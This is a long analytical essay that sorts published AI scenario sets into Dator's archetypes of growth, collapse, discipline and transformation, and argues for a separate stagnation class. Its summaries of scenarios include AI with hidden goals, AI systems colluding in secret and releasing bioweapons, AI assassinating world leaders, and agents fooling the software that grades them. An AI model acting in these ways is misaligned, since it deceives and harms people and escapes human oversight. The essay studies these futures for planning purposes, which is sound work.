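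The scenarios therefore cover continued growth and transformation, cover discipline weakly, and leave out collapse and the flat future. This is largely because of the scales. The office explains that 1 and 5 mark the limits of what it considers plausible by 2030, rather than of what anyone could imagine. Even a capability score of 1 means AI that is well beyond the systems of 2026 and writes nearly all software, and the lowest adoption score means widespread use. A future in which AI stays as it is would fall below the bottom of the scale.

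The highest score for cooperation describes countries that agree on shared standards for governing AI but still compete and build AI weapons. A treaty to stop the most advanced AI would go beyond the top of the scale. Elsewhere in the document, a table of shocks that planners might consider gives universal support for safety standards as the example of something "we don't expect to happen".

The other limit is that the scenarios exclude action by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what difference they make. This is sensible, because nobody can test a ban on AI in schools against a scenario that already has one. But it rules out one of the main routes to a discipline scenario, in which Parliament decides that some work should stay with people. The office itself writes that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly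 if distrust led to major government intervention, but adds that such intervention is out of scope.

The rule applies only to Britain. In Take-Off, the United States has merged its leading AI companies into a public-private partnership and China has nationalised its AI sector. Foreign governments show some restraint in Augmented Growth, where allies agree on safety standards and international red lines keep people involved in most military uses of AI. But the economy booms in that scenario, and none of the five scenarios describes a foreign country giving up growth to limit AI.

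Augmented Growth is the only new scenario. The office had deliberately left out largely benign futures in 2023, and it added this one to balance risks and opportunities. But a more balanced set does not necessarily cover more kinds of future, and this addition was another scenario of continued growth. It replaced "Unpredictable Advanced AI", whose themes moved into Take-Off. The old scenario had the top score for capability but only 2 for use, and it was the only one of the five 2023 scenarios in which people had very powerful AI but used it little. In the new set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The office concedes that laws, regulation or culture could keep adoption low even if AI became very capable. A society that had chosen restraint would probably have this combination of high capability and low adoption.

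Departments that use the set can narrow it further. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. A health service has good reasons to prepare for powerful AI, but this choice removed Slow Burn, the scenario with the most public resistance to AI in healthcare.

### Ten endings from a European think tank

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is also for policymakers, particularly European ones. The centre, a think tank in Brussels, wrote five scenarios, each with two endings.

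Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. They kept nine that were reasonably independent of each other and turned them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI at least triples the speed of AI research, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The centre says they then examined the answers two or three at a time, discarded inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant combinations, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

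One of the nine questions is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, sign a binding agreement that restricts the development of AI above some threshold. Such an agreement would go well beyond the highest level on the British cooperation scale, and including the question gave the team a reason to write about restraint.

Two other factors, a public backlash and a global economic crisis, did not make the final nine. The team defined a backlash as more than seven in ten people in the United States, Europe and China wanting work on better AI to stop altogether. It classed both factors as causes that act through the nine, since a backlash makes a treaty more likely and a crisis makes it harder to pay for bigger AI models. This avoids counting the same influence twice, but it also means that the team treats a world recession as something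 that slows AI down, not as a possible future in its own right.

The team also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought these futures unlikely.

The ten endings fall at different dates, so each label below describes society at the end of that story. The fit is medium or high unless the table lists it as low.

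| Scenario and ending | Class for society | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: A bright winter | Continued growth: after a crash in AI shares, AI becomes one more useful tool | Flat: AI progress levels off and life changes slowly |
| Plateau: Decentralised mayhem | Continued growth (low fit): business goes on behind stronger cyber defences | Collapse: ransomware overwhelms shops, logistics networks and local governments |
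| Big AI: The agent economy | Continued growth: many rich countries grow slightly faster | Transformation: people hand whole projects to AI |
| Big AI: Silicon blackmail | Continued growth: the American economy accelerates | Collapse, in Europe only: American AI companies pause their operations there |
| Diplomacy: Licensed utopia | Continued growth, with discipline second: world output grows by 7% a year under a treaty that limits AI | Transformation: people have more leisure and governments redistribute wealth on a large scale |
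| Diplomacy: Unstable pause | Discipline: the United States and China keep their best AI off the market for safety's sake | Continued growth: both go on developing it internally |
| Arms race: Hot war | Collapse (low fit): the two countries bomb each other's bases and data centres | Continued growth, if the war ends soon |
| Arms race: Multipolar world | Discipline: governments restrict military and commercial AI to avoid a war | Collapse: markets crash and the world splits into three blocs |
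| Take-off: The cognitive revolution | Transformation: machines do most of the work and most countries pay a basic income | Discipline: people finally choose to slow down |
| Take-off: Loss of control | Collapse: AI takes power and the human population dwindles | Transformation: the remaining people live in comfort and machines spread to the stars |

This set has scenarios in all four of Dator's classes and lacks only a flat future. No other set in this group covers nearly as much, but the coverage is thinner in places than the table suggests.

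Whether the set includes a collapse scenario depends on how two of its stories end. "Hot war" stops in mid-2028, with aircraft carriers sunk, Taiwan's main chip factories on fire and both sides close to using nuclear weapons, so readers don't learn whether the world recovers. "Loss of control" has an epilogue running to 2196, when only 220 million people are left because birth rates have collapsed in the comfortable enclaves where AI keeps them. If that story stopped in early 2032, after AI systems had assassinated and replaced many of the world's leaders, it would fit transformation at least as well as collapse.

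In both discipline endings, the parties accept limits rather reluctantly. In Unstable pause, the head of the leading AI company tells the American president that wide release would bring enormous economic growth, and only the agreement with China is preventing it. The two countries are therefore giving up growth to survive, which meets the rule for the class. But neither has stopped development, and the president soon allows a twelve-month trial in sealed government data centres. In Multipolar world, the limits follow a nuclear standoff, and each side accepts them mainly because it fears the other. Dator had something more voluntary in mind, and the Houston class of new equilibrium might suit this ending better.

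Neither ending describes a society that simply prefers less AI. The closest example is the "AI-refusers" in the Diplomacy scenario, who hold technology-free gatherings and support businesses that guarantee human service. They grow from a fringe to millions, but the economy around them keeps automating.

The published overview would not help anyone find these classes. It places the five scenarios on two axes, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether a single actor or several develop the most advanced AI. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), who present the same stories in *Advanced AI*, note that the axes are not precisely defined and the positions are only approximate. Greater precision would not reveal the classes either. Hot war is a collapse and Multipolar world is a discipline future, but they belong to the same scenario and so share one position on the chart, and a workshop that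 used only the chart would miss the difference.

The Centre for Future Generations also concludes from its work that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". It reasons that even the AI of 2025 would change the nature of work and reshape cultural institutions once enough people used it.

"A bright winter" is a good test of this. A huge attempt to train a better AI model brings only modest gains, AI shares plunge and many start-ups fold. Then investors cautiously return. Doctors learn to check AI's suggestions, most people have time to adapt, and writers and artists increasingly work with AI instead of losing their jobs to it. By 2029, people increasingly see AI as an ordinary tool. Office work has changed, as it did when computers arrived, but the economy and its institutions continue much as before, so at the level of society this is business as usual. Five of the ten endings are continued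 growth, and most finance ministries would also see "The agent economy" as business as usual.

The statement is easier to defend for a single occupation. An accountant who relies on AI agents every day does not have the same job as before, and no ending leaves such jobs untouched. But the centre presents it as a lesson about society, and within a few lines goes from calling undisruptive futures unlikely to saying that there are none. Readers can weigh the first claim as a forecast, but the second could persuade them to stop looking for a future in which AI matters less than expected, which is the class of scenario the set lacks.

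### Four futures for jobs

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is for companies deciding how much to spend on AI and how much on training staff. It uses the standard two-by-two grid. One axis is whether AI progress up to 2030 is exponential or incremental. The other is workforce readiness, meaning whether the skills needed to work with AI are widespread or limited.

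Co-Pilot Economy is a high fit for continued growth, and no other class is a serious candidate. In this scenario, AI improves gradually and most workers know how to use it. An investment bubble bursts, but companies go on to find practical uses for AI, and output per worker rises faster than in the early 2020s.

Supercharged Progress, which combines exponential progress in AI with a well-prepared workforce, is a medium fit for continued growth. People still go to work, often to supervise hundreds of AI agents, and countries that invested early in training avoid mass unemployment. Transformation fits almost as well, because world output grows at nearly 10% a year, many occupations disappear and some governments experiment with a basic income.

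In Stalled Progress, AI keeps improving, though breakthroughs are rare and expensive, so this is a different future from the OECD's Progress Stalls despite the similar name. The benefit to the economy stalls because too few people have the skills to use AI well. Growth is patchy, wages are under pressure, and the paper lists economic stagnation among the main risks. The flat class is the best label, but the fit is low because there is still some growth. Continued growth is the alternative label.

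The Age of Displacement is the hardest scenario to place. In it, AI advances exponentially and workers can't keep up. Productivity soars and so do profits, mostly at a handful of companies that are almost as powerful as states. Wages fall around the world, poverty reaches a historic level, tax revenue shrinks and welfare systems can't cope. The rule for continued growth requires institutions that still work, and many of the institutions in this scenario don't. The rule for collapse requires a large fall in output, population or public order, which the scenario doesn't describe. It lists the breakdown of society's economic foundations only as a risk.

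As with the Global Scenario Group's Fortress World, collapse fits slightly better than continued growth, but the fit is low. Transformation is a secondary class because machines do more than half of all tasks and some companies let AI make decisions with little or no human oversight.

The square therefore gives one filled class, continued growth, and three weakly filled ones. Discipline is empty because the workforce readiness axis measures only whether people are able to work with AI. A country whose workers had all the necessary skills but which chose to keep AI out of its schools and hospitals would score as highly ready, and so would share a box with Co-Pilot Economy or Supercharged Progress, where AI is widely used. UNDP's example of a united but technologically stagnant society has the same fault.

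The World Economic Forum considers restraint in one sentence of The Age of Displacement. Some governments and industries try to limit mass automation, but competition makes the limits economically and politically impossible to keep. That is a forecast about a question a discipline scenario could have explored. A hospital group might want to know what would happen if such limits held for ten years, because it would then need far more nurses than it had planned for. The World Economic Forum's short article about the same four futures, *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs*, doesn't mention the attempts at restraint. Analysts who sort scenarios from summaries can easily miss such details.

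### Growth, constraint, transformation and collapse

*Unlocking Possibilities*, from the consulting firm EY, offers executives four futures for 2030, called Growth, Constraint, Transform and Collapse. These are almost exactly the names the Institute for the Future uses for Dator's four classes. EY says the scenarios come from its analysis of emerging signals and trends, and presents them as tools for strategic thinking rather than predictions.

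A set with these four titles looks complete before anyone reads it. The stories are short and mostly about companies, so the labels for society involve some guessing:

| EY's name | What happens by 2030 | Class for society | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | AI agents become very good at office functions such as finance and legal work | Continued growth (high fit) | None is close |
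| Transform | Artificial general intelligence lets companies automate complex work and reorganise completely | Transformation (low fit): there is little about how people live | Continued growth: companies still compete and employ people |
| Constraint | Faulty AI disrupts markets and misdiagnoses patients, and the public demands stricter rules | Continued growth, with discipline second (medium fit) | Flat: companies adopt AI slowly |
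| Collapse | One organisation gains an overwhelming lead in AI and dominates every business based on knowledge | Continued growth (low fit) | Collapse: a subheading has the monopoly bringing down key infrastructure |

The Constraint scenario resembles the invented example of a ban on driverless lorries that gives engineers time to make them safe. People are angry about AI that doesn't work properly, and companies that can prove theirs is reliable do well. Nobody gives up working AI for the sake of something that matters more. But public pressure does limit the use of AI, which is enough to give the scenario discipline as a secondary label.

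The label "collapse" is much harder to justify, because the scenario describes a working economy with one very powerful company in it. EY's Danish office accurately subtitles this future "Market dominance and power shift". One subheading is about infrastructure, but the story beneath it is about market concentration. The office asks executives how they will change direction, protect their intellectual property and reduce their dependence on a single supplier. The businesses that succeed find niches that complement the dominant system.

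The name makes more sense when applied to the AI industry, where competition has collapsed and rival developers may have gone out of business. It might also fit Houston's broader definition, if the system is the AI market and a permanent monopoly counts as dysfunction. But an analyst could just as well call the scenario a Houston transformation, because the market now runs on new rules.

Other sets contain similar concentrations of power under other names. In the UK government's Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market for leading AI. In Silicon blackmail, five American companies dominate and are rumoured to have quietly divided the world market between them. Neither scenario is a collapse of society, and dominance by a single company would not by itself amount to one.

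So the set uses the names of all four archetypes without covering them all. Its continued growth scenario fits the archetype, its discipline and transformation scenarios fit weakly, and its collapse scenario does not describe a collapse. The labels make this gap harder to notice than it would be in an unlabelled set, because an executive could tick off all four classes without ever asking what the company would do if its customers had no money or the banks stopped working.

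A small change would turn this future into a real collapse. If banks, hospitals and tax offices all depended on the dominant provider and its systems failed for months, wages would go unpaid, hospitals would lose their records and governments couldn't collect taxes. Executives could still use that scenario to answer EY's question about relying on one provider, but they would probably answer it differently.

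## AI scenario sets from researchers and forecasters

Civil servants and executives use scenarios to plan budgets and businesses. People who study advanced AI often write them to argue about whether humans can keep control of it. Their scenario sets can go through the same check as the others. Each label below describes society at the end of the story unless stated otherwise. One person assigned all the labels.

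### One forecast with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy. They started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and scrapped many drafts before they had a story they found plausible, which became the "race" ending. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

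The endings diverge in late 2027, when a committee must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, a model that may have hidden goals. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using it. American and Chinese AI systems build rival armies and then secretly agree on a joint successor, which releases biological weapons in mid-2030. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. This ending is a collapse with a high fit, because humans die out. The strongest alternative is transformation, because the machines then spread through the solar system.

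An analyst who stopped at the end of 2029 would label the race ending differently, as a fairly pleasant transformation. By then, most diseases are curable, poverty is over, and people either pretend to work or live on a luxurious basic income.

The slowdown ending is a transformation scenario, again with a high fit, although its name could easily lead someone to classify it as discipline. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a model that speeds up AI research 20-fold instead of 70-fold. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than the best humans in every field, still arrives by April 2028. A year later robots are commonplace, many people live on a basic income, and a tiny circle controls the AI. Continued growth is the best alternative classification, since elections, the stock market and private fortunes all survive. American and Chinese diplomats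 discuss pausing AI development but take no action.

*AI 2027* therefore covers the collapse and transformation classes but none of the others. Kokotajlo and his co-authors were making a single forecast, so these gaps are not a fault. They also asked for more scenarios, especially from people who disagreed with them.

The dates have moved since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the authors' median estimates shifted toward 2030. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him. Later dates don't affect the labels. Sceptics object that a chain of individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole, which is a good reason to doubt the forecast. This doesn't affect the labels either, because a coverage check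 doesn't depend on how likely a scenario is.

### A slowdown with 85% growth

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a different kind of scenario, *AI 2040*. It describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing toward superintelligence. The two countries track nearly all AI chips, make AI research public and raise a shared limit on AI capability in small steps. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

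Plan A is a recommendation, although it presents the effects of the deal as predictions. It puts the chance of something like the deal happening at only 5–20%.

Plan A resembles the discipline archetype in that a treaty holds back the most powerful AI for a decade, but its economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s. Governments then cap growth at one doubling per year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone receives a citizens' dividend, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

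Plan A meets the decision rules for both discipline and transformation. People have deliberately limited growth to survive, even if the limit is 100% a year, and technology has changed life so much that most people no longer live on wages. Transformation is the better main label because it describes how people live, and discipline is second. Discipline is also the second label for "Licensed utopia", from the Centre for Future Generations. An analyst who classified AI capability instead of society could reasonably put discipline first for Plan A.

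The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, expects this "slow" world to change faster than the fast one that most AI enthusiasts imagine. Plan A will look like a severe limit on growth to someone who shares that expectation, but hardly a limit to someone who expects AI to add one or two percentage points to growth.

The AI Futures Project contrasts Plan A with four other plans, called B, C, D and S. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) combines A and S into a single plan for a global pause, and groups B, C and more or less D as plans for a world that keeps racing. He also mentions "fortifying" a pause so that it can last indefinitely. A scenario about such a pause would fit the discipline archetype much more clearly than Plan A does. But Larsen (2026), one of the Plan A scenario's authors, says in the post *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked out a rival plan as a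 scenario in nearly as much depth. Larsen wants a large set of competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive, and the group so far has one of each.

### Four strategies for governing AI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses four scenarios to organise about 400 research questions. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and want the world to be able to halt dangerous AI. They call the scenarios illustrative and expect the actual future to be a mix of them.

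Each scenario is a way of governing AI. None has an end date, so these labels describe society while the strategy is in force:

| Scenario | Class for society | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Discipline (medium fit): countries stop work on the most advanced AI, perhaps for decades, and accept slower benefits | Continued growth: the rest of the economy carries on |
| US National Project | Transformation (low fit): the government races to superintelligence, but there is little about how people live | Collapse: the risks of war and of losing control of AI are both high |
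| Light-Touch | Continued growth (medium fit): companies develop AI much as they do today, with fast economic benefits | Collapse: Barnett and Scher think this arrangement cannot last |
| Threat of Sabotage | Discipline (low fit): AI progress stays slow, but only because each country threatens its rival's projects | Continued growth: nobody has chosen to limit their own AI |

Threat of Sabotage does not fit the decision rules well. The rule for discipline seems to assume that people have limited their own growth, but in this scenario each country would go ahead if its rival let it. Stagnation doesn't fit either, because the slow progress is somebody's choice.

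None of Barnett and Scher's scenarios fits the Collapse archetype, although their title includes the word "extinction" and they write about collapse throughout. They rate every scenario for four dangers (loss of control, misuse, war and the locking-in of a bad regime), and all except the halt score "high" for at least one. But their diagram of how one scenario might lead to another assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at each step, and they describe no society after a catastrophe. This suits their purpose, which is to prevent a catastrophe, but their scenarios would not help a reader plan food supplies for the years after one. EY's set has a scenario called Collapse, but it does not describe a collapse either.

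### Five worlds and twelve outcomes

Two older lists cover a wider range. In April 2023, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak published *Five Worlds of AI*, which describes five extreme cases to make the assumptions behind arguments about AI explicit. They borrowed the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 named five worlds that differed in which mathematical problems are hard. Unlike Impagliazzo's worlds, theirs do not correspond to mutually exclusive conjectures, and they thought reality might be a mixture or something not on their list.

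| World | Class for society | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Continued growth (medium fit): AI improves productivity, but far less than people expected | Flat: AI's effect on society is limited |
| Futurama | Continued growth (medium fit): AI is a tool that reduces poverty | Transformation: the change is as great as the industrial revolution |
| AI-Dystopia | Continued growth (low fit): AI enriches a tiny elite and civilisation recognisably continues | Collapse: there are massive job losses |
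| Singularia | Transformation (high fit): godlike AI provides unlimited abundance | None is close |
| Paperclipalypse | Collapse (high fit): AI causes human extinction | Transformation: a machine civilisation replaces the human one |

Futurama and AI-Dystopia have the same technology, and Aaronson and Barak accept that different people might give the two names to the same future. Their worlds differ partly in how welcome they are, as Bezold's archetypes do. In the comments on the post, for example, the physicist John Preskill asked where the world was in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that it probably belonged inside Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. Dator would class it as transformation regardless of how one felt about it.

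Aaronson and Barak do not give deliberate restraint its own world. They compare AI-Fizzle to nuclear power, which many people think fell short of its promise mostly for social and political reasons. They ask whether AI could also fizzle "by political fiat", but turn to costs without answering. Their set therefore covers the discipline archetype only partly at best, like the OECD's set, where policy was one possible cause of a stall.

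The omission carried over when others reused the list. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 245 forecasters answering *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) together gave Futurama 30.6%, AI-Dystopia 24.4% and Singularia 19%. The first two, both varieties of continued growth, received more than half of the probability. A forecaster who expected a lasting ban on AI had no obvious world to choose except perhaps AI-Fizzle, which would also have covered a technical failure.

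The physicist Max Tegmark had already included restraint in *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book with a list of twelve outcomes. *The 12 Futures of AI*, a summary for general readers, gives the book's main message as the idea that none of these futures is inevitable and people can choose. The labels here rest on Tegmark's short definitions:

| Class for society | Tegmark's outcomes | Reason | Strongest alternative |
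|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Libertarian utopia, Egalitarian utopia, Benevolent dictator, Protector god, Enslaved god, Gatekeeper | People live with cyborgs or uploaded minds, or superintelligence shapes their lives | Discipline, for Gatekeeper: an AI exists only to stop anyone from building another superintelligence |
| Collapse | Conquerors, Descendants, Zookeeper, Self-destruction | Humans die out, or only a few remain in captivity | Transformation, for the first three: machines replace humans as the leading intelligence |
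| Discipline | 1984, Reversion | A surveillance state bans some AI research, or people return to a life like that of the Amish | Collapse, for Reversion: people give up most modern technology |

Tegmark's list has no continued-growth scenario, such as one where software gets somewhat better and people keep going to work. In every outcome, people either build superintelligence or something prevents them from ever doing so.

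One discipline outcome is a police state, and the other is a society with horse-and-cart technology. Neither is a society that keeps most of its technology and freely decides to use less AI, but the coverage check still counts the discipline class as full.

### A map from November 2026

*Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026), a map on a personal blog, uses six questions to reach ten endings, with at least one in each of Dator's four classes. The first question is whether people build superintelligence. If they do, the next is whether they can give it their own values. If they don't, the next is whether lesser AI automates almost all jobs anyway.

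"Enduring Complementarity", an ending without superintelligence in which most jobs survive, is continued growth. "Misuse Doom" and "Classic Doom" are collapses. In "Misuse Doom", an AI ends the world by following orders, possibly by helping a legitimate laboratory run so many pathogen experiments that one accidentally causes a pandemic. Six endings fit transformation, because either superintelligence arrives and people survive it, or ordinary AI takes nearly all the jobs. "Permanent Underclass" is the least certain fit of the six, since it could also count as continued growth if the economy expands without most people.

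The remaining ending is "Butlerian Jihad", named after the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. It fits the discipline archetype best, and collapse is the next-best fit if the revolt is violent enough. On the map, it branches directly from the present, separately from the question of whether people reach superintelligence. Aaronson and Barak's list has no such branch, so it can place a ban on AI and a technical failure in the same world.

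### Eleven sets together

The table combines these six sets with the five from institutions. "Full" means a scenario has the class as its main label with a high or medium fit. "Partial" means the class appears only as a secondary label, with a low fit, or as a possible cause. Stagnation here means that society as a whole levels off, not just AI capability.

| Set | Continued growth | Collapse | Discipline | Transformation | Stagnation |
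|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | Partial | Empty | Partial | Partial | Empty |
| UK government | Full | Empty | Partial | Full | Empty |
| Centre for Future Generations | Full | Full | Full | Full | Empty |
| World Economic Forum | Full | Partial | Empty | Partial | Partial |
| EY | Full | Empty | Partial | Partial | Empty |
| *AI 2027* | Empty | Full | Empty | Full | Empty |
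| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Empty | Empty | Partial | Full | Empty |
| Barnett and Scher | Full | Empty | Full | Partial | Empty |
| Aaronson and Barak | Full | Full | Partial | Full | Empty |
| Tegmark | Empty | Full | Full | Full | Empty |
| Borretti | Full | Full | Full | Full | Empty |
| **Full / partial / empty** | **7 / 1 / 3** | **5 / 1 / 5** | **4 / 5 / 2** | **7 / 4 / 0** | **0 / 1 / 10** |

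Institutions and researchers tend to leave out different archetypes. Only one of the five institutional sets includes a full collapse, compared with four of the six researchers' sets. Continued growth appears at least partially in every institutional set but is missing from three of the researchers' sets. Dator remarks that clients dislike collapse, which might explain part of the difference. The purpose of each set probably explains more, because someone who writes to warn about superintelligence has little reason to describe an ordinary economy in 2035.

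Some of the counts depend heavily on doubtful labels. The count for collapse depends most on whether AI takeovers are included. If they counted as transformation instead, only Tegmark's and Borretti's sets would still have a full collapse. Tegmark's would keep one because humanity can destroy itself without AI, and Borretti's because the AI in "Misuse Doom" obeys its operator. The Centre for Future Generations' set would keep a partial one, because "Hot war" is a low fit for collapse and involves no takeover. *AI 2027* and the five worlds would have none, so the number of sets with no collapse would rise from five to seven. More generous labelling would lower that number. Collapse is the strongest alternative label for the UK government's "Open Frontier", EY's "Collapse" and Barnett and Scher's "US National Project", and switching all three to it would leave only two sets without a collapse.

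Labelling Plan A mainly as discipline would raise the number of sets with a full discipline scenario from four to five and lower the number with a full transformation scenario from seven to six. If an analyst instead placed Barnett and Scher's halt and both of the Centre for Future Generations' discipline endings under other archetypes, only two sets would have a full discipline scenario. Ignoring policy that appears only as a possible cause would remove discipline from the OECD's set and from the five worlds, leaving four sets without it.

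Transformation looks well covered partly because the rule for counting a scenario as one is loose. Dator's 2009 definition requires a posthuman form of life, which the UK government's "Take-Off" and the Centre for Future Generations' "The cognitive revolution" lack. Under that definition, at most five sets would have a full transformation.

The stagnation column changes most. Flat was the strongest alternative label for at least one scenario in the sets from the OECD, the UK government, the Centre for Future Generations, EY, and Aaronson and Barak. Switching those labels to Flat would raise the number of sets with some stagnation from one to six. The label also depends on whether it describes AI capability or the economy, because AI capability levels off in the OECD's Progress Stalls, the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau and AI-Fizzle while the economy keeps growing.

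Some researchers consider a levelling-off plausible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers two paths more likely than others, though with low confidence. In one, AI progress levels off before AI matches human abilities in general. In the other, AI passes that point and moves fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence. The paper also recommends preparing with a diverse set of scenarios. But *AI 2027*, Plan A, Barnett and Scher's strategies and Borretti's map include no flat society, even under the generous labelling.

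These counts can't show how often AI scenarios in general leave out a class. There are only eleven sets, and they aren't a random sample. All are in English, and none comes from China, although several of the stories depend on what China does. The sets also overlap in authorship and ideas. Kokotajlo and several colleagues worked on both *AI 2027* and Plan A, and Barnett and Scher built their scenarios partly from other people's. If *AI 2027* and Plan A were treated as one set, four of ten sets would have no collapse scenario, instead of five of eleven.

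Only one person sorted the scenarios, and a second reader might well disagree about Plan A or Threat of Sabotage. The cells also ignore length and detail. Tegmark's one-sentence definition of Conquerors is enough to make collapse "full", and so is the many-page account in *AI 2027* of how humanity loses control.

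## Stagnation: AI progress or its effects level off

Of the eleven AI scenario sets, only the World Economic Forum's has even a partial stagnation scenario at the level of society. One reason may be that the word covers three different futures, each of which can happen without the other two:

- **Capability plateau:** the best AI systems stop getting better.
- **Stalled use:** AI keeps getting better, but it does not spread to more people and firms, or into more of their work.
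- **Weak effect:** AI spreads, but the economy grows about as fast as it would have without it.

Stagnation could take any of three forms in a hospital's X-ray department. If capability plateaus, the software that reads scans is no better in 2035 than it was in 2027. If use stalls, much better software is on sale, but the hospital can't connect it to its patient records. If the effect is weak, every radiologist uses the software, but they spend the time they save on checking its work, so the hospital treats no more patients than before. Nobody has chosen to hold AI back in any of these cases, so none of them fits the discipline archetype.

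In slides for a talk called *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar division into three stages: invention, which produces new methods and capabilities; innovation, which turns them into products; and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and adapt to them. In a capability plateau, invention stops, while use can stall at either of the later stages. Narayanan also stresses that there is a big gap between models and products, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

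### How to recognise each kind

The sign of a capability plateau is a long period, perhaps two years, in which no new model beats the older ones on unfamiliar tasks. A plateau is easier to establish than a slowdown. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from August 2026, argues that test scores can rank AI models but can't show how many times better one is than another. Without such a scale, an analyst can't easily prove that the rate of progress has halved, but a ranking is enough to show that progress has stopped. However, scores also level off when models already pass nearly everything on a test, so the test has to include tasks that the best models still fail.

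Use has stalled if the models improve but firms use AI no more intensively from year to year. The share of firms that use AI at all is a poor measure of this once most of them do. Better measures are the number of firms that have moved from trials to regular use across the business, or the number of tasks they let AI do without supervision.

If AI use keeps rising but output per hour worked grows no faster than before, that is a sign of a weak effect. Profits are easier to ask about in a survey, but they can mislead. For example, if every bakery in a town uses AI to cut costs and competition forces them all to lower their prices, customers gain but profits stay the same.

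### A class of its own?

Dator set flat images of the future aside, and the Houston version calls a flat future collapse if the system used to grow. Neither works well for AI. Suppose a country's economy grew by 2% a year before AI arrived:

| Scenario | Dator's class | Houston class |
|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving, and the economy still grows by 2% | Continued growth | Baseline for the economy, but collapse for AI research if its progress ends for good |
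| AI improves but doesn't spread, and the economy still grows by 2% | Continued growth | Baseline for most firms, but possibly collapse for companies that sell AI |
| AI spreads, and the economy still grows by 2% | Continued growth | Baseline for the economy, but transformation for office work if it now runs on new rules |
| The economy stops growing for good, though most people remain comfortable | None | Collapse |

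Dator's scheme puts the first three scenarios in the same class as the UK government's Augmented Growth, in which AI helps to produce a boom, so a set containing only AI booms would seem to cover all three. The Houston scheme puts a comfortable country with a flat economy in the same class as one where public order has broken down. Planners who prepare for the breakdown will be wrongly prepared for the flat economy.

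A separate class would prevent both mistakes. It would also distinguish limits that nobody chose, such as technical obstacles, from deliberate ones, such as a ban on AI. This matters because a parliament can repeal only the ban.

One reasonable objection is that "stagnation" would describe the technology and not the society, since in the first three rows of the table society is growing as usual with a technology that has disappointed its promoters. Another is that a plateau may turn out to be a pause. A third is that the three kinds of stagnation call for different responses. More research, for example, won't help a firm that can't fit existing AI into its work.

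The first objection is correct. A society should be labelled flat only when its economy is flat, and the first three rows should stay under continued growth, with a note of what has levelled off. The second objection also applies to other classes, since societies can recover from collapse too. Setting a fixed end date resolves it. Naming the kind of stagnation resolves the third. With these conditions, the flat future should have its own class.

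### Slow spread with continuing growth

In April 2025, Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential essay that looks at first like a stagnation scenario. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent, and they expect AI's effects to unfold gradually, over decades. They present "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it.

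"AI as Normal Technology" fails all three tests for stagnation. In its account, AI can keep improving, because most of the delay comes after invention, and use spreads slowly but does not stall. The long-run effect is not weak either, since the essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies and calls both transformative. The essay therefore belongs under continued growth.

The strongest alternative label depends on the end date. An analyst who stopped in 2030 might find AI in many offices but little effect on growth figures, and could reasonably choose "flat" if nothing else was making the economy grow. By 2060, the same future should have produced decades of growth. "Discipline" is a weaker alternative at either date, because treating AI as normal would involve some regulation without giving up growth.

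*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first. It objects that this doesn't make AI a continuation of past technologies, because the early years of a much bigger change could look the same. If that is right, the slow start leads to transformation. A few years of slow adoption can't show which view is correct, because both predict it. Neither view predicts stagnation, although the early years of either could be mistaken for it.

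### Plateaus that events have passed

Some stagnation scenarios have dates, so they can be compared with what has happened since. In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau, which Özcan and colleagues published in July 2025, AI progress levels off by late 2026. Developers have used up the good text on the internet (a "data wall"), and AI agents learn to fool the software that grades their practice tasks instead of mastering them. Businesses take years to fit AI into complicated work, and investors stop paying for ever-larger data centres.

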